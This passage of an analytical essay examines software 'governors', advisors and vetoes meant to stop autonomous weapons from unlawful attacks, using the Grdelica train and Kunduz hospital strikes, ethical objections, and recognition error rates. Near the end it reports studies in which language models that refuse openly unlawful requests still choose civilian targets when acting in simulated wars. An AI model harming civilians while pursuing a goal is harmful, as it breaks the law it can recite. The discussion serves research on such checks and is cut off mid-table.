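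Deception could also endanger protected people. Researchers have altered objects so that software misreads them while humans notice nothing odd, and the same technique might hide a real emblem or create a false one. Galliott and Scholz cite a later experiment in which a different type of recognition software made no mistakes on the same altered road signs. They accept that this needs more research, and success with road signs is weak evidence that a missile's software would recognise a hospital in bad weather. They also want developers to share code and images worldwide so that others can find weaknesses and poorer states can afford the technology. Sharing would probably help, though it would also let deceivers test their methods on a copy of the software.

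### The train at Grdelica

On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge in Serbia's Grdelica gorge as a passenger train was crossing. Two bombs hit the train. The *Final Report to the Prosecutor*, by a committee at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), gives at least ten dead. Amnesty International counts 12, while the Serbian Ministry of Defence's *Twenty Years of Rocketing the Train in Grdelica* gives 15 identified dead and an assumed total of more than 50.

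The operator guiding the first bomb was watching an aim point on a screen about five inches across. Wesley Clark, NATO's commander in Europe, said the train appeared with less than a second to go, too late to divert the bomb. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who analysed the video, thought there had been considerably more time. The committee estimated that even if Wenz was right, the operator probably had less than seven or eight seconds.

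A veto might have worked on Wenz's account but probably not on Clark's. To miss by 50 metres, a bomb with *t* seconds left must accelerate sideways at about 2 × 50 / *t*² metres per second squared. With one second left, that is 100, or ten times the acceleration of gravity. With seven seconds left, it is about 2, or a fifth of gravity, so the software would have some time to recognise the train before steering away. Disarming the bomb would take less time than steering it away, though the falling casing could still kill people.

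It is less clear what the veto should have detected. A civilian train displays no protective emblem, isn't a fixed site and can't surrender, so it fits none of the categories on Galliott and Scholz's list, even though they use such a case as an example. The veto would need an extra rule, such as aborting if a train comes into view. But the committee considered the bridge a lawful target, so whether to hit it with a train on it was a question of proportionality, which the veto was supposed to avoid. A flat rule would always spare the train, which seems reasonable when the strike could wait ten minutes, but an enemy could exploit the rule by leaving carriages on important bridges.

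The veto software would also have needed images of the scene. The ICTY calls the bombs laser-guided but quotes a US official who called one of them electro-optically guided. An electro-optical bomb carries a camera, which could have supplied them. A laser-guided bomb follows a spot of reflected laser light and doesn't produce images, so the software would have had to run on the aircraft and use its camera.

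The second bomb is more troubling. The operator knew by then that the first had hit a train, and aimed the second at the other end of the bridge. Smoke and cloud obscured the view, and the train had slid forward. The committee's members disagreed about whether this attack involved recklessness, but they all recommended against an investigation.

The smoke would have hindered image recognition as it did the operator. The train was also no longer unexpected, so it might not have triggered the veto even in clear air if someone had updated the target data. A rule against striking an aim point hidden from the seeker would have been more useful, as would waiting for the smoke to clear.

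### The hospital at Kunduz

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130U gunship, a large plane with side-firing guns, attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières (Doctors Without Borders) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) found that the crew watched the compound for 68 minutes, then fired 211 rounds in half an hour. The investigators counted at least 30 dead. Doctors Without Borders (2016) puts the toll at 42, including 14 of its staff.

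The crew thought they were firing at a Taliban-held Afghan intelligence compound about 400 metres from the hospital. They had been circling at a distance to avoid a threat from the ground, which made their sensors less accurate, so the target's coordinates pointed their camera at an empty field. They searched nearby and settled on the hospital. After they moved overhead, the same coordinates pointed the camera at the correct building, and one operator questioned whether they had the right target. But the ground force had described a walled compound with an arched gate, and the crew decided the hospital matched this description better.

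Software that recognised emblems probably wouldn't have helped, because the roof had two MSF flags but no red cross or red crescent. US Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* notes that no internationally recognised symbol was readily visible to the crew at night. According to *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), most humanitarian medical organisations use their own logos, even when they could get permission to use the red cross.

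Checking the location would very likely have worked. The hospital had been on the US no-strike list for almost a year, with the correct coordinates. At 2:07 a.m., a minute before firing, the crew radioed their target's position to a headquarters, which didn't acknowledge the message. Staff at another headquarters matched the coordinates to the hospital at about 2:33, and the firing stopped five minutes later. A program on the aircraft could have made the same match before the first shot, without recognising anything in an image. The program would have had to run in the aircraft's fire-control system, because a gun's shells have no seeker to carry it. It might also have failed earlier in the night, when the position error was roughly 300 metres, almost the distance between the two compounds.

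The aircraft did not have the no-strike list. It had taken off 69 minutes early without the usual briefing, and when a headquarters emailed the crew the hospital's location, a communications system failure kept the message from arriving. CENTCOM (2016) reports that commanders responded by loading the no-strike database onto aircraft before flight and verifying the coordinates of MSF and similar facilities. A veto at Kunduz would therefore have needed mostly ordinary technology.

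Kunduz supports an advisor almost as strongly as a veto, though. The crew didn't know the building was a hospital, so a clear warning would probably have stopped them. A veto would have mattered only if they had dismissed the warning. They might have, because the controller on the ground had told them the Taliban held the compound and that the nine people they could see were hostile.

### Could a hospital signal its status to a weapon?

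Nobody seems to have published a trial of a weapon that turns away from a protected site. The closest thing is a demonstration of emblem recognition in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021), which uses nearly the same list of protected things as Galliott and Scholz. It shows a standard object detector finding the markings on a mobile military hospital's tents and trucks, but this is an illustration and gives little evidence of how often the detector would fail. In *Taming the Killer Robot*, Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt later extended the idea and suggested that a minimally-just framework could inform the design of any autonomous weapon. The veto, originally a check on humans, would then also be a minimum standard for machines.

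Hospitals could make themselves easier to recognise by sending out a signal. Hinck and colleagues propose an emblem that weapons could detect at several frequencies. A weapon that detected it would destroy itself or ask a human to abort the attack. Some medical ships and aircraft already identify themselves with light and radio signals, under rules that states adopted in 1977. An underwater vehicle like Welsh's might recognise a hospital ship by its signal more easily than by its paintwork, if it could receive the signal, but a simple signal is easy to fake.

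The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is working on a hard-to-fake emblem for computers. Its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* describes a "digital emblem" that would mark the servers and networks of hospitals and aid organisations as protected from cyber operations. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has a working group on the emblem, and Fainchtein and colleagues set out the group's draft requirements. Attackers must be able to confirm that an emblem is authentic without alerting the target, because otherwise they wouldn't risk checking. The owner must be able to remove an emblem that attracts attacks. The general design can't assume internet access.

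A missile would need much the same things. However, the current work covers only assets with an internet domain name, and a seeker pointed at a roof has no domain name to look up. Fainchtein and colleagues mention that later standards could tie an emblem to a physical object, for example with an attached chip. For weapons, the emblem would probably also need to include a location, because an enemy could otherwise move a genuine chip to an ammunition store.

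Digital emblems will not be ready soon. IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* requires the working group to finish the requirements first, then the architecture, then the protocol. The requirements were still a draft in July 2026, when the ICRC launched the project's second phase, according to the Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026). A related technical report, ITU's *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*, is due in January 2028. Until digital emblems are ready, lists of coordinates are a more practical basis for a veto.

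### The price of refusing

Protected sites turn up unexpectedly in only a small share of attacks, so most of the attacks that even an accurate veto refused would be lawful. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 attacks are heading for such a site, and that the veto catches nine of them and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest. It would block about 100 lawful attacks, or 11 for each protected site it saved. That trade-off may be good when the target is a bridge and the aircraft can come back, but it is very bad when the target is a missile battery that is firing at a ship. Someone must also choose, before launch, a safe place for an aborted bomb to come down.

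An out-of-date list can make a weapon wrongly refuse a strike as well as fail to recognize a protected site. If a clinic closed last year, its entry may still protect whoever has moved in. The list was right at Kunduz partly because MSF kept sending its coordinates to the military. A missile that has spent months in storage would need its list updated just before launch.

After enough mistaken refusals, commanders would want to switch the veto off. Galliott and Scholz would hard-code the rules but don't discuss this pressure. Soldiers could die if the veto can't be switched off, but an easy off switch might leave it disabled for most of the war. Requiring two people to authorise switching it off, as Arkin does for overriding the system to fire a forbidden shot, seems a sensible compromise.

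A veto might also make operators less careful. Galliott and Scholz warn that with MaxAI, people who let a machine make difficult decisions may lose the skill to make them. They expect a veto to avoid this problem because normal targeting procedures continue around it. But people can follow a procedure less carefully when they think something else will catch their mistakes. At Kunduz, the ground commander relied on a description from Afghan forces, and the crew relied on the ground commander. If the crew had also believed that their guns would not fire on a listed hospital, they might have taken the lack of a refusal as confirmation that they had the right building. On a night when the list hadn't arrived, that would have been worse than having no veto. A veto should therefore at least warn the crew when it has no current list to check.

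## The case against relying on governors at all

The proposals for governors, advisors and vetoes all assume that software checks on an attack can do some good. Other critics think it is a mistake to trust software with any part of a decision to kill. Several of their objections would stand even if a weapon's sensors never misidentified anything.

### Rules without judgement

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), Noel Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to choose the weapon and aim that will do the least harm, and the US military already has software for this, called "bugsplat". The hard problem is whether to attack at all. Suppose a school with 200 children is near the target. Better software might select a bomb that kills 50 children instead of 200, but it can't determine whether the target is worth those 50 lives.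 Sharkey thinks only an accountable human commander can decide that.

Ronald Arkin's collateral damage estimator handles the easy part of judging proportionality. For the hard part, it looks up an answer in a table that people filled in beforehand. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) describes a case where this might not work. An autonomous aircraft finds an enemy leader in a city, where cars come and go and a school bus might drive up at any moment. The leader's importance also depends on how the war is going, so a score assigned at launch may be wrong an hour later. The report quotes Peter Asaro, who has written extensively on military robots, calling proportionality "abstract, not easily quantified, and highly relative to specific contexts".

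The lack of a common scale is a problem for people too, though. No commander knows how to weigh a radar station against a child's life, and two reasonable commanders could disagree about the same strike. The critics therefore need to show both that software can't calculate the answer and that human judgement is better than an educated guess. Human Rights Watch quotes the law professor Michael Schmitt on how difficult the rule is to apply, but he wrote a reply disagreeing with its report.

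The best reply is to restrict the weapon so that it never has to weigh civilian lives against military advantage. Arkin's table allows an attack with no expected collateral damage at every level of military necessity. A navy could delete the columns that cover expected collateral damage, so that the weapon fired only when no civilian harm was expected. It would then hold fire on many lawful targets. That could be tolerable for a vehicle hunting warships in a closed zone, but it would make a weapon nearly useless in a city.

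A more radical objection, from an essay on the University of Oxford's politics blog, is that a governor could give the right answer every time and still not act ethically or legally. It would merely act in accordance with the law, as a stone does by not killing anyone. In the essay's sense, judging means choosing between meaningful alternatives and bearing responsibility for the choice, and an algorithm does neither.

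An obvious objection is that people in a hospital care more about whether the bomb falls than about whether anyone exercised judgment. The essay answers that outcomes matter ethically because someone is responsible for them. That is hard to believe, because deaths in a flood matter even when nobody is responsible for the flood. But the essay does support a useful warning that a governor's permission isn't a legal opinion and commanders shouldn't treat it as one.

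### Whose rules?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias, who wrote the paper *Is the Concept of an Ethical Governor Philosophically Sound?*, firmly rejected the idea of war drones that act morally. He told Reisener and Lehr (2012), in *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, that using autonomous war robots would be justifiable only in an alternative universe. He wrote his dissertation on machines as bearers of rights, so he isn't simply hostile to machines. The two main reasons to agree with him are that a governor isn't a moral agent and that its rules serve whoever writes them.

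Seumas Miller (2025), a philosopher who writes on the ethics of lethal force, argues that software can't recognise moral properties such as innocence, so programmers have to use physical features in their place. For example, a weapon might shoot only at two-legged figures that carry weapons, wear light blue uniforms and aren't close to other two-legged figures. Miller doubts that any such list of features will reliably match what a competent soldier would judge to be right.

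Soldiers can't see innocence either, however, so they also rely on visible signs such as uniforms, rifles and white flags. Armies adopted uniforms and protective emblems partly so that strangers could tell each other's status at a distance. Miller's point is much stronger in a war where fighters dress as civilians, because soldiers then have to infer people's intentions from their behaviour.

Some philosophers add that a machine can't act for the right reasons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* attributes this view to Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who also argue that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to a code. The paper rejects both arguments and finds nothing wrong in principle with autonomous weapons. Acting for the right reasons matters when we praise or blame someone, but a soldier who spares a prisoner only from fear of a court martial has still done good, and a governor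 could do the same good without any motive.

Sharkey thinks the terms "ethical governor" and "guilt" are misleading. He compares the governor to a thermostat. Suppose a care home owner turns down the heating to save money and elderly residents get hypothermia. A court forces the owner to install a thermostat permanently set to a safe temperature. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical, because the people who had it installed made the moral decision. Sharkey would prefer a neutral name such as "weapons disabler" for Arkin's guilt function.

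He is right about the words, but the example supports the use of governors fairly well. The thermostat keeps the residents warm despite the owner's callousness because an outsider chose the temperature and the owner can't change it. In Arkin's design, by contrast, both people who authorise a change to the stored laws of war could belong to the army that uses the weapon.

This makes the second part of the objection more serious than the first. Miller says Israeli forces in Gaza appear to use AI targeting systems with an extremely permissive version of proportionality, which puts tens of civilians at extreme risk for a single target. If so, a governor with the same limits would permit the same strikes. Nyagudi Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, writes that an autonomous weapon can be only as ethical as its owner. He adds that outsiders could verify its compliance only by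 capturing the weapon, taking it apart and decompiling its software. An inspection agreement might let them verify compliance without capturing the weapon, but armies are unlikely to offer their rules of engagement for inspection.

Even a well-meaning programmer might not know which rules to write. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, points out that moral philosophers have no consistent theory to offer. For example, a rescue robot designed to save the most lives would go to the larger group, while one designed to give everyone an equal chance would ignore group size. This is a better argument against encoding ethics in general than against Arkin's governor, which encodes law. States have already negotiated the laws of war despite their moral disagreements, though they left proportionality vague.

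### Who is to blame?

Robert Sparrow's argument about blame in *Killer Robots* (2007) depends on an unusual example, in which an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft understood the situation and acted for a reason, perhaps the burden of guarding prisoners or revenge for destroyed robots, and not because of a malfunction. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge.

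Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he says, we treat our enemies like vermin. He then considers three candidates:

- **The programmers.** They may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. They also built it to make choices they couldn't predict, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
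- **The commanding officer.** An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer would be taking the blame for decisions they didn't control.
- **The machine.** Punishment has to make the offender suffer, and it's hard to imagine a machine suffering in a way that would satisfy a grieving relative. If it could, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a human soldier.

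Sparrow illustrates the responsibility gap by comparing autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy that their commanders don't fully control them but not enough to be responsible for what they do. He concludes that using the weapons would be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

Arkin's reply is the responsibility advisor, through which an officer signs for the weapon's use. But Sparrow had already considered the idea that an officer accepts the risk by sending the weapon, and signing doesn't give the officer any more control over what the weapon does.

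Arkin has a better reply in the governor itself. In Sparrow's example, the aircraft bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own. A weapon with Arkin's governor is designed to follow a fixed rule against attacking people who have surrendered, and it has no motive for revenge. If it bombs them anyway, someone left out the rule, the sensors failed to detect the surrender, or the software contained a bug. Investigators could then ask who was careless, as they usually would. Sparrow accepts that existing autonomous weapons are like other long-range weapons that may go astray, and a rigid governor would keep a weapon closer to these. But the reply is weaker if a developer replaces the fixed rules with software that learns during the mission.

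Miller denies that there is a moral gap. He starts with an ordinary drone strike, in which an analyst identifies a man burying a bomb, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each does something different, but they share an aim and depend on each other to achieve it. Miller therefore holds each responsible for the man's death, jointly with the others.

The same reasoning covers an autonomous weapon, except that the weapon isn't a member of the team. If politicians and commanders knew, or should have known, that the weapon was unpredictable and used it anyway, they are responsible for the unjust deaths that follow. Designers, manufacturers and operators who knew share that responsibility. In his policy note *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (2025), Miller accepts that there may still be a legal gap, but he thinks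 armed forces can close such gaps by writing the relevant duties into people's jobs in advance. They could then punish people according to their contribution, usually commanders more than subordinates, and courts might hold a whole unit criminally liable.

Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, similarly thinks Sparrow is too quick to excuse the people who deploy the weapon. They may not know what it will do at a particular moment, but they know it might do something unexpected, and they impose that risk on everyone nearby. Leveringhaus also points out that states can compensate victims of wrongs that no commander ordered. The United States compensated Afghan families after one of its soldiers, Robert Bales, left his base without permission and went on a shooting rampage.

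Compensation isn't blame, but the argument about risk seems right for any weapon that an army is likely to use soon. Sparrow's remaining worry is mostly practical. If thirty people each contributed slightly to a massacre, they may all be responsible in Miller's sense without any of them having done enough to justify a serious punishment. This can happen without an autonomous weapon, as several separate failures contributed to the attack on the hospital at Kunduz. A governor would add rule-writers and programmers to the people involved, though its logs might make it easier to find out who did what.

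### The power to hold fire

Some critics would object to a machine killing people even if the governor worked perfectly and it were clear whom to blame if it failed. One version of this objection is that nobody should be killed unless a human has carefully considered and made that specific decision, just as no court should convict someone by algorithm, however accurate. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) calls for human control over the use of force on ethical as well as legal grounds.

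This view is often expressed in terms of dignity. Leveringhaus considers a case in which a person decides to attack enemy combatants in general and the machine then picks one of them. Leveringhaus thinks the machine's choice doesn't violate that soldier's dignity, because killing in war is already impersonal. An artillery crew fires at an enemy position without knowing who will die, and who dies depends on who happens to be there.

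If dignity rules out autonomous weapons, it probably rules out much of modern warfare as well. In the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO pilots released bombs from 15,000 feet at coordinates someone had given them, and never saw their targets. A critic might answer that the gunner at least understands what death is, but Leveringhaus doubts that the pilots were thinking mainly about the value of human life.

*Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) reassesses the ethical case for letting robots pick targets and defends a related objection based on respect for enemy soldiers. Sparrow's critics describe him as arguing that such weapons fail to express respect for enemy combatants, or even express disrespect. Their reply, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that the supposed difference between these weapons and accepted ones is illusory. Leveringhaus's artillery example is a good reason to agree with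 them.

Leveringhaus has a different argument, from human agency, which I find no obvious way for a governor to answer.

 

Soldiers can refuse an order, and many have declined to shoot an enemy they were entitled to kill. They may act from pity or mercy, or because the death would achieve nothing. An autonomous weapon removes the last point at which someone could choose to hold fire. Human Rights Watch similarly considers empathy one of the best safeguards for civilians.

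A governor is no substitute for human judgment, because it only blocks attacks that break a rule. Houston Cantwell declined to carry out a lawful strike in Afghanistan. If a drone's orders had required that strike, Arkin's governor would have allowed it, provided the expected damage was within the governor's limits.

Leveringhaus doesn't think this settles the matter. Enemy combatants have no right to be spared, so a large enough reduction in deaths could justify giving up the chance of mercy. Advocates of autonomous weapons have to show that the reduction is real. Discretion is risky too, since a soldier who is free to disobey a lawful order is also free to commit a crime that a governor might have prevented.

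If software were better than people at sparing civilians, an army could use it to advise people instead of replacing them. That would keep both the software's accuracy and the chance that a person shows mercy. This is a strong argument wherever the weapon has a working link to an operator. It doesn't help with Sean Welsh's submerged vehicle, which has nobody to advise, so the weapon must either act alone or not attack.

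### Making the weapons easier to accept

Sharkey's most political objection is that the promise of a governor does harm before anyone has built one that works. He calls governor projects "hopeware". If lawmakers believe that engineers will soon make robots humane, they have less reason to restrict the robots now.

The lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, arguing against a ban on autonomous weapons, wrote that leading roboticists were working on algorithms for distinction and proportionality. Sharkey notes that they cited only Arkin, whose governor depends on other people's future systems to recognise civilians. They had treated a proposal for the last stage of a weapon as evidence that someone was solving the earlier stages.

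Sharkey quotes a 2012 report for the US Defense Department, which says that treating unmanned systems as moral reasoners "distracts from designing appropriate rules of engagement". Human Rights Watch thinks robotics will probably advance faster than the intelligence needed to control the robots, so armies may deploy the weapons before that intelligence is ready. It expects armies to be reluctant to give the weapons up once they have paid for them.

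Precision weapons may already have had a similar effect. Leveringhaus discusses the hypothesis that armies use them in crowded places, where accidents are bound to happen, because they trust the technology. Sharkey similarly blames the "illusion of accuracy" of remotely piloted drones for expanding the area in which people fight. Queen Mary University of London's *the ethics of violent technologies* describes the work of Elke Schwarz, who was puzzled that governments present violence as more justified when the methods are sophisticated.

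None of this proves that governors have made autonomous weapons more acceptable. Arkin has been fairly candid about what his prototype couldn't do, and critics could make the same objection to almost any safety research. Developers also don't seem to need governors as an excuse, since Scaleout publicised its target-picking drone without mentioning one. Still, the objection gives engineers a good reason to avoid the word "ethical" and to publish what their software can't recognise.

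### The complaint that a governor blocks too much

Musandu objects to Arkin's governor for nearly the opposite reason. He supports autonomous weapons and thinks the governor would make them ineffective. The governor sits after the part of the system that proposes attacks, so he calls it a "bottleneck" in a fight where speed matters. He also predicts that it would have too few constraints to cover the variety of real situations and would become a "choke" that prevents many legitimate attacks.

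Musandu is partly right about the constraints, because a missing obligation does block lawful attacks, but a missing prohibition allows unlawful ones. His complaint about speed is less convincing, because a computer can test a list of logical formulas very quickly. The search for a release position might take longer, but he gives no timings.

His alternative turns the target's characteristics into a coded key, and the weapon switches on only if the key matches a rule. The key includes whether the target is hostile, neutral or friendly, and which other targets are nearby. One rule forbids the attack, another gives a human the option of carrying it out, and a third has the weapon track a surrendering target without firing. If a key triggers more than one rule, the weapon waits for a new key, which could delay an attack as much as Arkin's governor would. The system also depends just as heavily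 on correct identification.

Musandu also wants the weapon to learn, which Arkin's governor can't do. He says unsupervised learning should only restrain attacks, never start them. Yet his "Gotcha" rule lets a weapon attack after learning from observation that a target is hostile. This sort of exception may tempt a military that finds a governor too restrictive, and it would bring back the unpredictability that worries Sparrow.

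### Which objections apply when a human decides

Most of these arguments are about weapons that act alone. They apply differently when a person approves each attack:

| Objection | Remotely piloted weapon without a governor | Ethical advisor | Embedded veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software can't judge proportionality | No | Only if it rates proportionality | No, if it has a short fixed list |
| The rules serve their author | No | Yes, through what it warns about | Yes, through what it protects |
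| Nobody can fairly be blamed | Rarely | Sometimes, if the operator relies on it | Rarely |
| Nobody can show mercy | No | No | No |
| It makes weapons easier to accept | Yes, if people overrate its accuracy | Yes | Yes |
| It blocks lawful attacks | No | No, but it can delay them | Yes |

The Oxford essay explicitly exempts drone pilots from its complaint about judgement. They may be thousands of miles away, but they often watch a person for hours or days before firing. A veto also leaves the operator free to show mercy, because it can only prevent killing.

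Blame is harder to assign when the machine is an advisor. Sparrow discusses a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, the pilot has made the final decision but based it on an earlier one by the machine, and Sparrow doubts that we can simply blame the pilot. Miller would answer that analysts and operators have a duty not to rely too heavily on the machine, but they can meet that duty only if they have the time and information to check the machine's output.

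Leveringhaus accepts that the chance for a human on the loop to override a weapon can be "vanishingly small", in which case the objection from human agency applies almost as strongly as it does to a weapon acting alone. Sparrow expects armies to move toward greater autonomy, because human approval slows a weapon down and depends on a communications link that the enemy can attack. If a piloted weapon's software takes over when the link fails, the objections to autonomous weapons apply to it from that moment.

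## Can software tell a lawful attack from an unlawful one?

A governor needs facts before it can apply rules. Ronald Arkin's team supplied the facts from a simulator, so their demonstration doesn't show whether software could get them from a camera or sonar. Recognising a warship is easier than recognising a marked hospital, which is easier than telling that a soldier is surrendering or that a civilian has joined the fighting. Judging whether an attack would do excessive harm is probably hardest.

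### Why 95% accuracy can be far too low

Suppose a drone can see 1,000 people, 20 of them lawful targets, and its software is right 95% of the time about targets and 95% of the time about everyone else. It marks 19 of the 20 targets and 49 of the other 980 people, so only 28% of the 68 people it marks are lawful targets.

The difficulty is that protected people heavily outnumber targets. For nine in ten of its marks to be correct, the software could wrongly mark only two of the 980 protected people, so it would have to be right about them 99.8% of the time. Overall accuracy is even less informative, because software that never marked anyone would be right about 98% of the crowd.

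The same software would do well against a tank army. If 900 of 1,000 vehicles were enemy armour, it would mark 855 of those and five other vehicles, so more than 99% of the vehicles it marked would be enemy armour.

A governor could help a lot in the crowd. If it checked the 68 marked people, was also right 95% of the time and made errors independent of the first program's, it would leave 18 targets and two or three protected people marked. But if both programs used the same camera, they would probably share many mistakes, and most of the 49 protected people would stay marked.

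### Tanks and warships

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at the Hamburg University of Technology, thinks finding a tank, a fighter jet or a bunker is a fairly simple object recognition task. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), he adds that radar, heat and sound can support the camera. He accepts that some anti-tank weapons, which detect vehicles by sound or ground vibrations, could attack a bulldozer or a tractor.

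*A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) describes an existing artillery shell, the SMArt 155, which searches an area about 150 metres in radius and attacks an object that meets two of three criteria: shape, material and temperature. No human confirms the target. The paper also shows two British FV434 armoured vehicles, one belonging to engineers and the other to medics. Small painted emblems are almost the only difference between them, so a weapon that checked only shape, material and temperature couldn't distinguish the ambulance from the engineers' vehicle.

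Armed forces say more about their trials than about their software's error rates. In May 2025 Britain held its largest military AI trial so far, across land, sea and air. ASDNews' *Largest Ever UK Defence AI Trial Conducted Across Land, Sea and Air* (2025) reports that the trial produced data for developing and validating recognition software. That is a step towards measuring the software's error rate, but outsiders may never see the result. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* reports that the Ministry of Defence refused to give details of its military AI programmes.

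Academic tests are easier to inspect, but their mix of images can make the results misleading. The training set for *SAMChat* (2025), a small model built to detect anti-aircraft missile sites in satellite pictures, had 101 images of sites and 200 of civilian places. About a third of the images showed a site, but almost none of the Earth's surface does. An air force couldn't use even an excellent score on a similar mix to estimate how many false alarms to expect.

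### Marked hospitals and ambulances

A red cross has a fixed shape and colour, so modern software should easily learn to recognise it in daylight. Yet nobody seems to have published a test of how often targeting software does so. The detector that found the markings on a mobile hospital's tents and trucks was only an illustration.

In April 2026, Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* pointed out that the Pentagon does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise humanitarian workers and has no clear standard for measuring whether they do. Developers train these systems mainly to detect threats, and protective emblems appear to be missing from the training data. Such a system could mistake aid workers for military forces because they travel in convoys, sometimes in armoured vehicles, work from secure compounds and use radios heavily.

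Just Security proposes a pass/fail test in which software fails if it recommends a strike when a protected emblem is present. The test would take fairly few resources to run, but it should include conditions that make the emblem hard to see. Hinck and colleagues note that the painted emblem shows up only in visible light, so a thermal camera may miss it. Low resolution, bad weather or a branch across the roof could also hide it.

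### Surrender and wounds

Wood argues that a weapon can recognise surrender without understanding a soldier's intentions, which critics of autonomous weapons often say is necessary. He reasons that the law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so the weapon only has to recognise the expression, such as laying down weapons and raising hands, or hoisting a white flag. Wood thinks machines can do this reliably, but the examples he cites are South Korean sentry guns whose claimed abilities reporters described in 2015. Those claims are weak evidence that a drone could recognise surrender while looking down through smoke.

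Hinck and colleagues suggest adapting pose estimation, in which software works out a person's posture from an image. They reproduce pictures that drones took just before dropping explosives. Some show wounded men or medics with a stretcher, and others show soldiers hiding in ambush. Someone lying still in a ditch could be wounded or waiting to attack, so posture alone won't always show which. In 2024 the researchers still had to collect the training data, which they suggested taking from internet videos, video games and films.

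Another option is to attach radio tags to all weapons and treat anyone without a tag as protected. This would avoid having to interpret posture, but every country would have to take part. A soldier could also remove the tag from a rifle, and enemy drones would then treat the soldier as protected.

Wounds are harder to recognize because people don't signal them on purpose. The law protects those who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, and Wood argues that this depends on the information an attacker can reasonably get. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and look at a man before firing, which the pilot of a fast jet can't do. A weapon with poor sensors might therefore attack lawfully where a soldier on the spot would have to hold fire. That may well be the correct reading of the law, but it means a governor could follow the law and still let the weapon kill someone helpless.

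### Civilians who join the fighting

Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Wood concedes that such participation is often hard to see. Someone standing on a roof may be a lookout, and someone talking on a phone may be directing mortar fire.

His solution is to treat everyone as a civilian until there is clear evidence otherwise, such as a person aiming a weapon at friendly troops. A programmer could easily write that rule into a governor. It would spare many people whom soldiers may lawfully attack, but the governor would classify people by what they are holding and where they are pointing it instead of by their role.

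A governor with Wood's rule would have blocked the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The aid worker had loaded water jugs into a car, and the US military reportedly thought the jugs were explosives. Just Security speculates that software trained on old car-bomb footage may have contributed to the mistake. The rule would have prevented the strike because loading a car isn't aiming a weapon. For the same reason, it would have prevented the strike even if the car had contained a bomb, and commanders worried about car bombs might not accept that.

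### Excessive harm, and what language models know about the law

Critics doubt that proportionality can be written as a rule. Researchers have recently asked the more modest question of how well language models apply the laws of war to situations described in words. These tests leave out perception, so they cover only part of a governor's job, which is applying the law once the facts are established.

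The models know the rules quite well. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ranged from about 81% to 95%. But one question describes an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians for a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm isn't excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions, so a model can answer correctly without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

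Models are also good at refusing openly unlawful requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, who gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help with violations such as targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4o refused more than 98%. In a real war, though, someone who orders the bombing of a school is likely to describe it as a barracks.

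GPT-4o did much worse when it had to act in a simulated war. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 chose actions for countries in conflict. All three chose some civilian targets. Gemini averaged 0.9 civilian strikes per simulation and LLaMA 3.47. The attacks' average civilian harm score rose from 16.5 early in the crises to 27.7 late in them. These models are now old, but the contrast supports one of Arkin's basic ideas. A system that can recognise a violation when asked may still commit one while pursuing a goal, which is a reason to have a separate check.

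*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with names and places disguised. Each model wrote a battle plan, and other models graded it using checklists by military lawyers. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law 92% of the times it could have broken it, and the weakest of the large models complied about 76% of the time. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of the total.

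Three small models that could run on a laptop had compliance of only 31% to 38.5%. When the researchers compressed them to 4-bit precision, which makes a model smaller and faster, compliance fell to between 7.5% and 14.5%. This matters for a weapon out of contact, because it has to carry its own computer. The larger models now have stronger successors, and small ones will improve too, but a governor on a torpedo can't be assumed to perform like a model in a data centre.

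A smaller experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest to a governor's actual task. Five large models read 27 battle plans and decided whether each was lawful, first with the lawyers' checklist and then using their own judgement. The percentages imply that 13 plans were lawful and 14 weren't, which makes it possible to work out the last row:

| Average of five models | With checklist | Without checklist |
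|---|---|---|
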